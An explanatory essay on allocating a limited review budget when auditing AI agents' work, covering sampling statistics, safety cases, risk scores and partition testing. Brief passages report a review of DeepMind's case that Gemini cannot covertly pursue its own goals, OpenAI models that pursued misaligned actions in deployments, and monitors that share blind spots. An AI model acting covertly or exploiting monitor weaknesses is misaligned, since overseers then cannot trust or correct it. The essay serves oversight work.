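# Adaptive auditing: spending a limited oversight budget where a safety claim is most likely to fail

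## What an audit can show with a limited budget

An audit tests a claim about a large body of work by examining part of it. Accountants do this with a company's transactions, tax agencies with returns, election officials with ballots, and software engineers with test inputs. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US overseer of company auditors, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items in an account or class of transactions. Auditors can rarely examine everything, so they have to choose which items to check. The simplest method is to choose at random. Adaptive auditing instead uses estimates of risk and the results of earlier checks to direct the remaining effort to where the claim seems most likely to fail.

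The problem is much older than AI, but AI has made it pressing by making output much easier to produce without making expert checking similarly easier. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company while the share of code changes written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%. Output per developer roughly doubled, and so did the load on each reviewer. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, so the thinner review did no visible damage by that measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier findings that many AI-written changes to shared code get no review, and that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written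 code.

### One agent, 10,000 tasks, 100 reviews

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that completed 10,000 tasks last month, issuing refunds, editing databases and answering customers. The company claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks end in a harmful action. This is a *safety claim*, a statement about the system that an audit could refute. An expert has to read the agent's transcript to tell whether a task ended in harm, and the budget covers 100 readings.

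Each task here is a *case*, one unit that the auditor can check. In other audits a case might be a ballot, a transaction or a prompt. The 100 readings are the *audit budget*, which could also be measured in expert hours. The agent is the *auditee*, the party or system under audit. Some auditees change their behaviour because of the audit.

The *allocation rule* determines which tasks the experts read. Under *uniform sampling*, tasks are drawn at random, each with the same chance of selection, here 1%. A *targeted audit* gives some tasks a higher chance because they look riskier, often based on a risk score (a number that predicts how likely or how serious a failure is). In an *adaptive audit*, earlier results influence which tasks come next or when checking stops. If the experts find bad refunds in two of the first 20 tasks, the auditor might choose refund tasks for the next 30. An audit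 is targeted but not adaptive if the auditor lists risky tasks in advance and sticks to the list.

### What uniform sampling can detect

Let p be the share of tasks that end in harm and n the number of random readings. One random task is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

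Suppose an agent's safety claim is just barely false, with p = 0.001, or 10 harmful tasks in the 10,000. An auditor who reads 100 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of catching at least one of the ten. Tripling the budget to 300 readings raises that chance to 26%. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p), or 2,995 readings, about thirty times what the company can pay for.

| True failure rate | Chance that 100 random reviews catch one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
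|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

In the formula, the month's tasks are a sample from a much longer stream, which is right if the claim is about how the agent behaves in general. If the claim covers only those 10,000 tasks, and auditors never read the same one twice, about 2,600 readings are enough, which is still 26 times the budget.

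Now suppose the experts read their 100 random tasks and find nothing wrong. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If n random cases include no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of operations, and said it was valid for n above 30.

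For the agent, the bound is 3/100, or 3%. An audit that finds no harmful tasks is therefore compatible with as many as 300 in the month, thirty times what the claim allows. That figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and people do misread it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, warns that using such a bound to assign frequencies to unobserved side effects can make some of them look more common than they are.

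Even reading 2,995 tasks would often fail to certify a good system, because the test allows no failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) works through the case of a 1-in-100 limit, which takes 299 clean results in a row to certify. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks has about the same chance of passing when the limit is 1 in 1,000. An auditor who wants to allow one failure and still certify that limit needs to read about 4,700 tasks.

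### What the baseline assumes and why it costs so much

These formulas are attractive because the auditor needs to know so little to use them. They hold whether the harmful tasks all involve refunds or are scattered across everything the agent does, and the auditor needs no theory of why the agent fails. But the auditor must sample at random from the same population that the claim is about. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, point out that software testers typically aim for even coverage of a program's possible inputs and outputs, while a developer releasing an AI system wants coverage of the way people will actually use it. A hundred tasks spread evenly over every task type is a sensible test set, but the rule of three doesn't apply to it if the claim concerns the month's real mix of work.

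The formulas also assume that a reviewer who reads a harmful transcript recognises the harm. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives an example of how much reviewers can miss. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax individuals fail to report. Its statistical adjustment for what the examiners missed raises the estimate from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the experts reviewing the agent's transcripts caught only half of its harmful actions, they would have to double their bound from 3% to 6%.

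The audit is expensive because failures are rare. The required sample grows in proportion to 1/p, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many readings, and at p = 0.001 an expert reads 999 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. The population size hardly affects the required sample. If the agent had handled 10 million tasks, the auditor would still need about 3,000 readings.

By the same arithmetic, an election audit needs only a small sample when the margin is wide. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, calculate that roughly 97 randomly chosen ballots, out of 13.7 million, could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, with at most a 10% chance of letting a wrong result stand. Obama's reported share was 61.1%, so the outcome could be wrong only if about one vote in nine had gone to the wrong candidate, and errors that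 common show up quickly. With a reported share of 52%, the expected sample rises to 3,860 ballots. A safety claim about 1 task in 1,000 resembles an extremely close election, because even rare errors could make it false, so checking it takes a large sample.

AI developers face this problem at a larger scale than any tax agency. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimate the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, which gives them more information than a yes or no. They then extrapolate from the worst queries in a small set to the worst in a much larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the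 true value 86% of the time. The method is useful, but it doesn't come with a guarantee, as the rule of three does. It also requires access to the model, which an auditor with only a log of last month's tasks doesn't have.

### Four goals for the same 100 reviews

Whether the company should sample uniformly depends on what it wants from the audit. It might want to find failures so that engineers can fix them, estimate how often the agent fails, certify that the failure rate is below a limit, or deter misconduct. An allocation rule that works well for one of these goals can be useless for another.

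Targeting can make an audit much more likely to find failures. Suppose the auditor suspects that harm happens only in the 500 tasks where the agent did something irreversible, and draws all 100 readings at random from those. If the suspicion is right, the ten harmful tasks make up 2% of the group, and the chance of catching at least one rises from 9.5% to 87%. If all ten are outside the group, the audit will catch none of them.

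*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) measured the gain from adaptive allocation on 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o agent in 70 airline customer-service scenarios. It weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a read-only lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. With a budget of 50 trials, the adaptive rule collected 86% of the weighted failures that perfect foresight could have collected, against 25% for uniform allocation. One reason is that 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed, and uniform allocation kept using trials on them. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, and at 700 trials uniform allocation reached 81%. But failures were common in this data (the paper's totals imply that more than a third of the trials failed), so the adaptive rule had many failures to learn from early on. An auditor looking for ten bad tasks in 10,000 may use the whole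 budget without finding one.

The same experiment shows what goes wrong when someone uses a failure-finding rule to estimate a rate. Weighted failures average about 1.3 per trial across all 824 trials. The 50 uniform trials come close, at 1.2, but the 50 adaptive trials give 4.3. Treating 4.3 as the agent's typical behaviour would overstate the problem more than threefold, because the rule favours cases likely to fail. An auditor can correct for this afterwards only by knowing each case's *inclusion probability*, the chance that the rule would select it, which is often unknown. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a common practice in which developers pick 10 to 50 test cases as they go along, and points out that cases chosen this freely can't measure average performance.

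Software testers have argued over this split for decades. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, separate "debug testing", which looks for bugs, from "operational testing", which feeds a program the inputs it would meet in normal use and waits for failures. Debug testing gives no defensible figure for how reliable the program is afterwards. It may not even produce the more reliable program, since testers using the method that finds the most failures can spend their time on trivial ones that users would almost never meet. But the analysis measures a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures, so it understates the case for debug testing where one rare failure could be a disaster.

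Certifying a system takes less evidence than estimating its failure rate, since the auditor only has to show that the rate is below the limit. But the auditor still needs evidence about every part of the claim. Zhou and colleagues point out that finding a failure mode (a sizeable group of cases on which the system performs below the required level) proves that the system isn't robust, while passing a targeted test suite doesn't prove that it is. If all 100 readings from the 500 irreversible tasks come back clean, the rule of three limits the failure rate within those 500 to about 3%. The readings provide no evidence about the other 9,500 tasks, so any conclusion about those depends on the hunch used to pick the 500.

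An audit can deter misconduct without finding any, but only if the auditee changes its behavior because it expects to be audited. If human contractors did the 10,000 tasks and one of them could gain $100 by cutting a corner, a 1% chance of review would deter that contractor only if the penalty exceeded $10,000. Targeting raises the chance of review for some tasks and lowers it for the rest, which weakens deterrence on the rest if the contractor can work out which tasks they are.

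An organisation with more than one goal can split its budget. GAO describes how the IRS did this for tax years 2019 and 2021. The IRS chose 1,500 returns by random draws within groups, giving every return some chance of selection, to estimate noncompliance across the population. It chose another 2,500 because they seemed likely to produce a large change in tax owed. If the company split its 100 readings in the same proportions, about 38 would go to uniform sampling. If all 38 came back clean, the company could conclude only that the agent's failure rate is at most about 8%, compared with 3% if it had sampled all 100 uniformly and found them clean. The value of the other 62 readings depends on how well the company can guess where the harm is.

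## Ranking the places where a safety claim may fail

A claim like "fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks end in a harmful action" doesn't distinguish between kinds of task, so an auditor who can read only 100 tasks can't use it to choose between refunds and database edits. The auditor has to break the claim into smaller ones and work out what would show each to be false before judging which failures are likely and which would matter most.

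### From one claim to a list of doubts

Engineers in dangerous industries write *safety cases*. The standard definition of a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies this definition to advanced AI. The main claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. Safety engineers use the word *defeater* for any reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

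In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein explain the types of defeater using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the conclusion, such as Tweety being a penguin. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as Tweety being a bat. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is true. For example, Tweety's species can fly, but Tweety is still too young.

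For the agent with 10,000 tasks, "fewer than 1 in 1,000" allows at most nine harmful tasks in the month. The auditor might allow four of those for refunds, two for database edits and three for answers to customers.

| Sub-claim | Observation that would defeat it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 refunds cause harm | A fifth harmful refund | Rebutting |
| At most 2 database edits cause harm | A third harmful edit, such as an unapproved deletion | Rebutting |
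| At most 3 answers cause harm | A fourth harmful answer, such as one revealing another customer's address | Rebutting |
| The log contains every task | A database change with no matching transcript | Undermining |
| Reviewers recognise harm | A reviewer passes a harmful transcript that the auditor planted | Undermining |
| The agent can do harm only through refunds, edits and answers | A harmful action of some other kind | Undercutting |

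A fifth harmful refund would break this argument for the company's overall claim without refuting the claim itself, since the agent might have done no harm anywhere else. The company would then have to show that edits and answers stayed well under their allowances. A missing transcript or a careless reviewer doesn't harm any customer, but either could make 100 clean readings useless as evidence.

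*Eliminative argumentation* supports a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, so a passed test adds confidence only if it removes a specific doubt. Goodenough and colleagues apply this approach to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, citing an expert review that found no ambiguities and usage logs that showed no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence and count four as eliminated, which they write as 4|6. The remaining two are that the people in the trials, or the conditions of use, might not have been typical.

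The count of resolved doubts is a poor guide to what to check next, because it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. Goodenough and colleagues themselves care more about which doubts remain than about the score, and an auditor with a limited budget has to choose among those remaining doubts.

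In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat every claim that depends on a doubtful part of the argument as unsupported until the doubt is resolved. An investigator may refute the doubt. If the doubt is right, the developer must change the argument, and perhaps the system, or openly accept the flaw as a small enough residual risk. They also want developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own cases to guard against confirmation bias.

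### What reviewers found in AI safety cases

Outside reviewers can find reasons for doubt that a developer missed. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The argument assumed that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and that an AI would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so.

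The reviewers looked for historical counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Both disasters required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, without any stealth. An auditor who spent the whole budget testing the model's stealth would have missed this route to harm.

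Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They listed 18 defeaters (reasons the argument might fail), 17 of them still unresolved, and rated six as high in severity for at least part of the argument. Two of the six are that the agent might act faster than its overseers can respond and that several safeguards might share one weakness. The list also includes the case's safety target of 1 in 10,000, because nobody had derived it from anything.

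Their table has a column for severity but none for likelihood, so it shows which doubts would be serious if true but not which to investigate first. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record, with 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, derived from 46 papers. The criteria include the defeater's severity, its likelihood, the reason for pursuing or dismissing it, and what should prompt another look.

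Rough probabilities are more useful for comparing doubts with one another than for calculating confidence in the whole argument. If we multiply the probabilities of all the parts, each extra uncertain part lowers the total, so a more thorough argument can look weaker than a careless one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on a fragment with seven parts and found that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each part, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95.

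### The financial auditor's risk model

Financial auditors have a standard way to turn a risk assessment into an amount of testing. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the terms. *Inherent risk* is how prone an item is to serious misstatement before any checks. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it as well. *Audit risk* is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. The standard contains no formula, but auditors learn one, which the audit-software vendor Fieldguide gives as

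audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor estimates that inherent risk for the agent's database edits is 0.8 and that the company's approval step has an even chance of catching a serious problem, so control risk is 0.5. The chance that a serious problem reaches the audit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To keep audit risk at 5%, detection risk can be at most 0.05 / 0.4 = 12.5%. The auditor can't lower inherent or control risk and can only choose how much to test.

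The formula for uniform sampling converts 12.5% into a number of readings. Suppose a "serious problem" means that at least 3% of a group's tasks are harmful. If reviewers always recognise harm and read n random tasks from a group with a serious problem, the probability that they miss it is at most 0.97^n.

| Group of tasks | Inherent risk | Control risk | Highest detection risk | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
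| Edits, approval step tested | 0.8 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 69 |
| Edits, approval step not tested | 0.8 | 1 | 6.25% | 92 |
| Answers to customers | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 23 |
| No credit for low risk or controls | 1 | 1 | 5% | 99 |

The untested approval step gets no credit because auditors can't assume that control risk is low. Wynne's *A New Approach to Risk Assessment by Auditors* explains that, under the international rules, an auditor who doesn't plan to test the controls must set the risk of misstatement equal to the inherent risk.

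The 5% is the chance, judged before the audit, that a serious problem exists and the auditor misses it. In the worked example, there is a 60% chance that no such problem exists, so the chance that one is present after a clean result is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7%.

The result also depends heavily on judgment. If the auditor had set inherent risk for edits at 0.4, the required readings would have fallen from 69 to 46 without any new evidence. The estimate of detection risk also has to be accurate for the problems that got past the company's controls. If the approval step and the reviewers rely on the same AI monitor to flag bad edits, an edit that gets past one will probably get past the other. Reading every transcript wouldn't solve this, since an auditor can check every item against the wrong criteria.

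The standards use the same reasoning without requiring these numbers. Under AS 1101, the higher the risk of misstatement, the lower the detection risk must be and the more evidence auditors need from testing. IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022), written by staff of the international standard-setter, explains that auditors must now assess inherent and control risk separately. They place inherent risk on a spectrum according to the likelihood and size of a possible misstatement, considering complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and openness to bias or fraud. The accountancy body ACCA describes risks near the top of the spectrum as "significant" and notes that auditors may need to prioritise risks when planning their response. The IAASB guide calls the process iterative because auditors refine their early expectations as the work proceeds.

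### Sampling dollars instead of items

Financial auditors can also sample at random in a way that makes larger items more likely to be chosen. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they draw dollars with equal probability and check the whole item that contains each chosen dollar. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, gives an example of five records whose absolute values add up to $11.75, or 1,175 cents. Drawing cents 399 and 1,007 selects the second record, worth 75 cents, and the fifth, worth $5.50. On any single draw, the fifth record has a 47% chance of being selected, compared with 6% for the second.

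Selecting items in proportion to their recorded amounts suits a claim about money, because a large item can contain a large error. But according to a report from the US National Academies, the method assumes that errors are overstatements no bigger than the recorded amount. A $5,000 invoice mistakenly recorded as $5 is no more likely to be selected than any other $5 item. If the agent's auditor weighted tasks by dollars refunded, a task that deleted a customer's records but refunded nothing would never be selected.

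### Where risk scores come from

Dollar value is one kind of risk score, but it is seldom enough for an AI agent. Other scores rank different cases highest and fail in different ways.

| Source of the score | Cases it favours | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Irreversible or expensive actions | Frequent small harms |
| Past incidents | Task types that have failed before | New kinds of failure, and tasks nobody reviewed |
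| Novelty | Unfamiliar tasks, or tasks just after an update | Familiar tasks that the agent has always got wrong |
| The model's own confidence | Tasks where the agent seemed unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement between models | Tasks that two models judge differently | Mistakes that both models make |
| Expert judgment | Tasks that fit a plausible story of harm | Harms the experts didn't imagine |

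Past incidents are the most direct evidence of how likely a failure is, but they describe the system as it was. After a model update, novelty may deserve more weight, and the international standard treats change and uncertainty as risk factors for similar reasons. Software can compute confidence and disagreement for all 10,000 tasks without using any expert hours. These signals work best on hard or ambiguous tasks, but if the agent has misunderstood the refund policy, it may apply its mistake with high confidence every time, and a second model with the same instructions may agree. A model's stated confidence is also weaker evidence because it comes from the system being audited. Experts can consider things that no log contains, such as what a deleted table was for, but consulting them uses the same hours that the audit is trying to save.

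### Testing a score before trusting it

A risk score is a prediction, so the auditor can test it. Reviewers read a random batch of tasks without seeing the scores, and the auditor then compares failure rates at high and low scores. The batch should be more recent than any data used to build the score.

Suppose reviewers find 20 harmful tasks in a random batch of 1,000, and 12 of the 20 are among the 100 tasks with the highest scores. The failure rate is 12% in that top tenth and 0.9% in the rest. A score unrelated to harm would have put about two of the 20 in the top tenth. The auditor should also try an obvious alternative, such as ranking by task type, because the score has added nothing if the alternative also places 12 of the 20 in its top 100.

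This test works only if the batch contains enough failures. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the batch would contain about one harmful task, and a score with no predictive value would still place a single failure in the top tenth 10% of the time. The auditor can instead use more common near misses, such as edits that an employee had to reverse. That shows whether the score predicts near misses, but the auditor still needs a reason to think that serious harms follow the same pattern.

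Records of earlier targeted audits are a bad test set for the score used to rank tasks. If reviewers have read only high-scoring tasks, every recorded failure has a high score, so even a useless score appears to catch every failure.

A score can also fail on new records after working on earlier ones. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider an AI system that predicts how badly each transaction is misstated, and warn that its accuracy on a new company's records is unknown in advance. When the predictions are good enough, they use them directly to guide the sampling. They also offer a more cautious method that uses the predictions only to adjust the estimate of total misstatement. If the predictions are unrelated to the errors that auditors find, this method gradually stops using them.

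### Why likelihood and severity need separate scores

An agent might fail once in 10 tasks in one group, at $50 per failure, and once in 10,000 tasks in another, at $50,000 per failure. The expected loss is $5 per task in both groups, so a single combined score ranks them equally. But finding a failure in the second group takes about a thousand times as many random readings. An auditor who gave each group 50 readings would almost certainly find the $50 failure and miss the $50,000 one. For the second group, it would make more sense to test the approval step that is supposed to stop the failure, or to design cases that try to provoke it.

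The way a formula combines the two scores can also change the ranking. Barrett and colleagues (2025) would first address doubts about the argument's logic, then those that could force the biggest redesign. They rank the remaining doubts by adding each one's probability to its impact and dividing by the effort of resolving it. A doubt's impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the main claim. Their example is a plan to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. The doubt that attacks can go unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt that managers under pressure might not shut the system down scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85.

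These inputs are hypothetical, and probability supplies over 90% of the numerator in both scores. Consider a third doubt with probability 0.2, impact 0.5 and effort 0.6. Under the published formula it scores 1.17 and ranks below the undetected attacks. If the auditor multiplied probability by impact instead of adding them, the third doubt would score 0.17 and rank above the undetected attacks, which would score 0.10. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, which the auditor can do only if the inputs have been kept separate.

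Severity weights can also lead an auditor to test something other than the safety claim. Under the claim "Fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks end in a harmful action", a harmful $20 refund and a wiped database each count as one failure. The 1-to-5 impact weights in the airline-agent study encourage auditors to concentrate on the worst possible outcomes, which may be more valuable than testing that claim. But if severity is what matters, the company should make a separate claim about severe harm, with its own limit.

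### Failures that nobody has found yet

A ranking based on known failures can favor whatever auditors already check most. Suppose refunds and database edits both go wrong 2% of the time, and last month's auditor read 90 refunds and 10 edits. On average, the auditor would find 1.8 bad refunds and 0.2 bad edits, so the incident log would make refunds look nine times as dangerous. If the next auditor divides 100 readings in proportion to past incidents, refunds get 90 again. Comparing failure rates instead of counts helps, but ten clean readings of edits are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

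Tests of safeguards can have the same bias. When OpenAI evaluated a new monitoring system, it replayed a small set of internal deployments in which its model had already pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards catch failures like the known ones, but much weaker evidence that they catch other kinds.

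*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that financial auditors who focus their risk assessment on error may overlook fraud. Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment leave different traces, so a risk score trained on one may be useless for detecting the other.

In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues include this worry in the argument itself, as a doubt that the designers had identified every relevant error. The last row of the agent's table records the same kind of doubt, and no score based on known harms can rank it. An auditor can still investigate it by asking outsiders for harms missing from the table and by reading some randomly chosen tasks, regardless of score. Both take some of the expert time available for the 100 readings. Finding a harmful task that fits none of the other rows would justify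 redrawing the table.

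## Dividing a fixed budget between groups of cases

After sorting the agent's tasks by risk, the auditor must decide how many of the 100 readings each group should get. A group whose cases the allocation rule treats alike is called a *stratum* (plural *strata*). The simplest plan is to set each stratum's quota before anyone reads a transcript and not change it, whatever the experts find.

Suppose stratum A holds 10% of the tasks, and 2% of those end in harm. Stratum B holds the other 90%, and 0.1% of those end in harm. In a month of 10,000 tasks, 20 tasks in A and nine in B end in harm, an overall failure rate of 0.29%. But the auditor might have ranked the strata backwards, with harm in 0.1% of A's tasks and 2% of B's. The table gives the chance that at least one of 100 tasks the auditor reads is harmful.

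| Division of the 100 readings | Ranking right (A 2%, B 0.1%) | Ranking wrong (A 0.1%, B 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 25% | 84% |
| All from A | 87% | 10% |
| 50 from each | 65% | 65% |

Compared with uniform sampling, reading only A more than triples the chance of finding a failure if the ranking is right, and cuts it to about a ninth if the ranking is wrong. The even split gives a 65% chance either way. If these are the only two possibilities, reading only A is best when the auditor is more than about 72% sure that A is riskier. Uniform sampling is best when the auditor is less than about 32% sure, and the even split is best in between.

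### The dispute over partition testing

Software testers have studied this choice since the 1980s. In *partition testing*, they divide a program's possible inputs into groups, such as one for each feature, and run a quota of tests from each group. In *random testing*, they draw from all the inputs at once. In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the dispute over which is better to two textbooks from the late 1970s. One called random testing "probably the poorest" method, and the other recommended it for a program's final tests.

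Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared random testing with partition testing by simulation. They divided the inputs of imaginary programs into 25 or 50 groups, and partition testing ran one test in each. A group had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. Partition testing was only slightly better, even though this setup should have suited it, since one test is usually enough to expose a group that nearly always fails. In the 25-group case, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 partition tests, so random testing was cheaper for the same result if each partition test cost over 28% more than a random test. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

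Hamlet and Taylor found this result so counterintuitive that they reran the simulation with many different settings in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They then changed the model so that failure-prone groups tended to be small, which makes them easy for random tests to miss. In one version, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time and random testing 48%, compared with 68% and 58% when size and failure rate were unrelated.

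Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitioning helps when testers can identify groups that fail much more often than average. Making every group internally uniform, which many testers aimed for, mattered little. They proposed "suspicion testing", which uses expert judgment as a risk score and runs extra tests on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, code that changed late in the project, or code that makes a designer uneasy.

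Hamlet and Taylor acknowledged a weakness in the simulations. In the case they reproduced, the imaginary programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more than a released program should. At that rate, 100 random tests will almost certainly find at least one failure, so even a better method can improve on them only slightly.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced simulation with algebra. If group i fails at rate θᵢ and gets nᵢ tests, the chance of finding at least one failure is

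1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

They showed that partition testing can be better than random testing, equal to it or much worse. It does well when some group has a high concentration of failures, and badly when the failures are in groups that get few tests. Most of their conditions require the tester to know the failure rates already. The exception is that partition testing never does worse than random testing if all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests.

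### Why proportional quotas are safe

Real groups are seldom the same size. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) extended the guarantee to groups of any size, provided that each group's quota is proportional to its size. With 100 readings, stratum A would get 10 and stratum B 90.

To see why this works, let wᵢ be group i's share of all inputs, so that its quota is n × wᵢ. The chance that every test passes is then

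[(1 − θ₁)^w₁ × (1 − θ₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^wₖ]^n

The expression in brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates. Under random testing, the chance that every test passes is

[w₁(1 − θ₁) + w₂(1 − θ₂) + … + wₖ(1 − θₖ)]^n

which uses the weighted arithmetic mean of the same pass rates. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the pass rates are the same. So proportional quotas are never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. They remove the risk that a random draw happens to take too few cases from the group that fails.

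The proof assumes that the groups don't overlap, that testers draw inputs at random within each group, with repeats allowed, and that both methods use the same number of tests. Chen and Yu later proved that no other quotas are safe for every program. If a group gets less than its proportional share and the program's only failures are a few rare ones in that group, random testing is more likely to find them.

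The guarantee does not cover the size of the gain, which can be tiny. In the A/B example, proportional quotas raise the chance of finding a failure from 25.2% to 25.3%, or from 83.90% to 83.93% if the ranking is wrong. Simeon Ntafos, co-author of the 1984 simulations, objected in 1998 that proportional quotas make the stronger method behave like the weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that they had never called the quotas optimal, only safe for a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. They added that quotas guarantee a test in every group. This matters most for small groups. A random sample of 100 readings has a 37% chance of missing a task type that makes up 1% of the work, while a proportional quota gives that type one reading.

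Quotas also have to be whole numbers. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, give the example of ten tests for groups holding 64% and 36% of the inputs. Exact quotas would be 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester has to use either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. Rounding breaks the strict guarantee but usually does little harm. Chen and colleagues describe a simple rounding procedure that gives every group one test, then repeatedly gives the next test to whichever group has had the smallest share of its inputs tested.

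An auditor who has some idea where the failures are can do better than proportional quotas. Chan and colleagues proved that an auditor can do this by ranking the groups correctly by failure rate, without knowing the rates themselves. Moving a test from a less failure-prone group to a more failure-prone one never lowers the chance of finding a failure. In the A/B example, if A is riskier, that chance rises from 25% with 10 readings in A to 65% with 50 and 87% with all 100.

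Chan and colleagues still advise against putting every test in the riskiest group. A program with several faults is unlikely to have all its failures in one group, and reading only from A would miss the nine harmful tasks in B. Testers may also have other goals, such as checking every feature.

If some failures cause greater losses than others, the auditor can set the quotas to reflect that. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, who looked for the quotas that give the lowest upper bound on expected losses when no test fails. These quotas are proportional to each stratum's size multiplied by the loss from a failure there. If a failure in A causes nine times the loss of one in B, the two strata should get 50 readings each, even if the auditor doesn't know which fails more often. An auditor who mainly wants a precise estimate of the overall failure rate would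 use a different rule, based on how much results vary within each stratum.

### When the auditor doesn't know the failure rates

Weyuker and Jeng, and later Chen and Yu, treated each group's failure rate as a fixed number. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated the rates as random variables to represent a tester's uncertainty about them. He assumed that the tester expects the same failure rate in every group, but that the actual rates vary independently. Under these assumptions, partition testing does worst when the rates are fixed and equal, where it only matches random testing. When the rates are uncertain, it is more likely than random testing to find a failure, and up to k times as likely with k groups.

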